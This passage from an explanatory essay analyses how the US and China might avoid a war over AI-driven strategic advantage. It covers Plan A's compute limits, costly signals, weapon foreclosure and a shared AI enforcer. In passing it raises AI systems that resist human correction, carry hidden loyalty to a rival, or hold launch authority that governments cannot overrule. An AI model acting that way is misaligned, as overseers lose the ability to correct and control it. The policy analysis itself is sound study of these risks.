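A pause can also make the next shift larger. Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centers but hold back from using them to improve AI as fast as possible. By Davidson's account, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. An advance that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare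 that he guessed a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, which gives about six weeks in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040. On either estimate, a government that feared cheating would have much less time to respond, and so more reason to cheat first.

A complete halt to building chips and data centers would avoid this danger, but Plan A warns that it might not last. If the halt collapsed after a decade, the race would resume, perhaps with the two countries on worse terms.

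Actual negotiations have not come close to any of this. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The most significant result was an agreement that November between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a new dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. So far, they have announced no limits on AI development and no inspections.

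### Making victory worth less

Birch can also reduce what Alder would gain by winning. If Birch prepared to wreck the strait's ports as it retreated, so that Alder could collect only 88% of the revenue, attacking would be no better for Alder than the best peace. Plan A relies partly on this idea. It places American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them, and expects the owners to destroy the chips before that happens.

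This threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt Birch more than losing would. It also does little to stop an attack made out of fear. If Birch bombs Alder's laboratory to remove a danger, it doesn't care whether it can use what is left. Trade and shared wealth also do little to prevent such attacks, though they may help when powers mainly want resources.

### Making promises believable

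A leader might instead keep its advantage and convince rivals that it won't use it. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, and ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even with an AI-enabled DSA. Ordinary diplomacy helps a little by showing what officials care about, but an aggressive government can make the same friendly statements as a peaceful one. To be convincing, a government has to give something up to signal its intentions, or make an attack impossible.

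They distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The initial expense of building a foreign base |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The expense of maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

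The examples of foreign bases come from research on how states show that they will defend an ally. Such spending works poorly as proof of restraint. In a simple version of Patell and Guest's model, peace is worth 0 to both sides and a preventive war is worth −2 to each. Once Alder has its lead, it would gain 5 from conquest if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Suppose Birch will attack now unless Alder first spends enough to prove its good intentions. A restrained Alder would spend up to 2 to avoid war. An aggressive Alder would spend up to 7, because avoiding war now also lets it gain 5 later. Birch learns nothing from the spending, because an aggressive Alder is more willing to do it than a restrained one.

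The penalty could instead depend on Alder's later conduct. If Alder would lose 6 by breaking its promise, conquest would leave even an aggressive Alder worse off, so Birch would not need to know which kind of government it faces.

Because of the power shift problem, it is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough to restrain a state that is already far ahead. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, but existing definitions of conflict could leave gaps. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-controlled weapons could fall outside that definition because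 it might involve no soldiers and last one night.

A third party could instead hold something valuable that a country would risk losing if it attacked. For example, the United States might put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. It is also hard to choose assets that will still matter to a country made enormously rich by AI. Patell and Guest speculate about using things AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

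Even a large penalty may not remove the incentive to attack if the government changes, which they call the type shift problem. A restrained leader may be replaced by an aggressive one or become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. In their model, if Birch would lose *c* in a preventive war and *V* if conquered, it waits only while the chance of such a change during its rival's lead is at most *c*/*V*. With *c* = 2 and *V* = 10, that is 20%, the same threshold as in the earlier example of a power that attacks only out of fear. In that example, a 5% yearly chance of an aggressive government made a four-year lead tolerable. At 2% a year, Birch could tolerate an 11-year lead.

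Reassurance is easier when rivals expect the lead to be temporary, because the leader's promise has to remain credible only until they catch up or find some other protection. But a temporary lead also makes an aggressive leader hurry, as in the earlier examples. A temporary lead therefore helps Alder reassure Birch only if Birch already thinks there is a fair chance that Alder will hold back, or if the penalties for attacking are large.

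#### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to conquer a rival even if it later wanted to. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to, no matter who asks. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that no secret system lacked the restriction, and that ordinary scientific research by AI had not produced a usable weapon.

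The restriction would also have to pass from each AI to the next, so an AI that helps build its successor would have to insist that the successor obey it. Such an AI might also resist people who tried to correct its mistakes.

Another possibility is a weapon that can fire only if its owner is under attack, which Drexler proposed in 1987 and called an active shield. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since ordinary weapons could still carry out a first strike. Alder might also fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, while Birch might hide a real one to keep them locked. Making a weapon disable itself when it crosses a border is easier, because this only requires detecting its location.

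Patell and Guest claim only that most of these measures might help if several are combined. If a rival is certain that the United States will gain a DSA and wants to use it, they doubt that reassurance would be enough without large policy changes and technical breakthroughs. Less would be needed if the rival were less certain. Suppose Birch sees a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, a 70% chance that Alder will get one if it is, and a 60% chance that Alder would use it. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 21%. In the earlier example, where an attack on Alder's AI project had a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, Birch attacked if the danger was above 18%. Reducing the chance that Alder would use a DSA from 60% to 50% lowers the danger to 17.5%, just low enough for Birch to wait.

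### Creating a common enforcer

A power that could punish every broken promise would remove the commitment problem. Plan A begins with a weaker safeguard, under which each side could destroy the other's new data centers, using built-in switches or force, if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo hopes this would let governments stop a race without starting a world war.

Davidson doubts that they would use it. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and starting a round of destruction that would cost both countries most of their AI industry. The destruction would also leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the stores that both would keep. If the deal also covered chip factories and robots, enforcing it could destroy most of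 the physical economy. Even a few days of hesitation might be enough for the country that cheated to win.

He tentatively suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but the systems could then respond to a false alarm by destroying the data centers before a human could intervene. Both governments would also have to believe that the AI had no hidden loyalty to the other. Plan A's open research might help them check, since outsiders could see how the system was trained.

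Later in the scenario, around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, once researchers are very confident that the systems share human values. Political leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI can refuse an order to launch. Astral Codex Ten explains that this is meant to stop people from starting a war or staging a coup. The arrangement amounts to a partial singleton, because no government can overrule the AI on the matters it controls.

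Some writers on AI forums argue that a singleton is unavoidable if cheap weapons can destroy civilization and nobody can defend against them. They reason that each additional holder adds danger, so a central authority has to keep the weapons from spreading. This argument is stronger the more holders there would be. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of using such a weapon, the chance of surviving a century is less than 1% with ten holders and 37% with two. If a singleton had a 1% chance per year of becoming a disastrous tyranny, its chance of avoiding that for a century would also be 37%, so replacing two holders with a singleton would not improve the odds.

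Supporters reply that even a selfish ruler might treat people well, because if AI makes goods extremely cheap, the ruler could give everyone a comfortable life with a tiny share of its resources. But nobody could force the ruler to keep doing so. The commitment problem between rival states would become one between the ruler and everyone else, who would have no army and perhaps no useful labor to withhold.

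The transition may be more dangerous than either arrangement. Whoever shapes the enforcer's values or controls its training could gain a lasting advantage, so a power that expects to lose that contest has the same reason to attack as Birch had before the sensor was finished. Rivals could reduce the danger by building the enforcer together and giving it their weapons in small batches. Fearon's result about small concessions suggests that this transfer could remain peaceful if no single batch changed the odds of winning a war very much. But the enforcer must eventually become strong enough to defeat any government that wants its weapons back, and each government has its last chance to refuse just before then.
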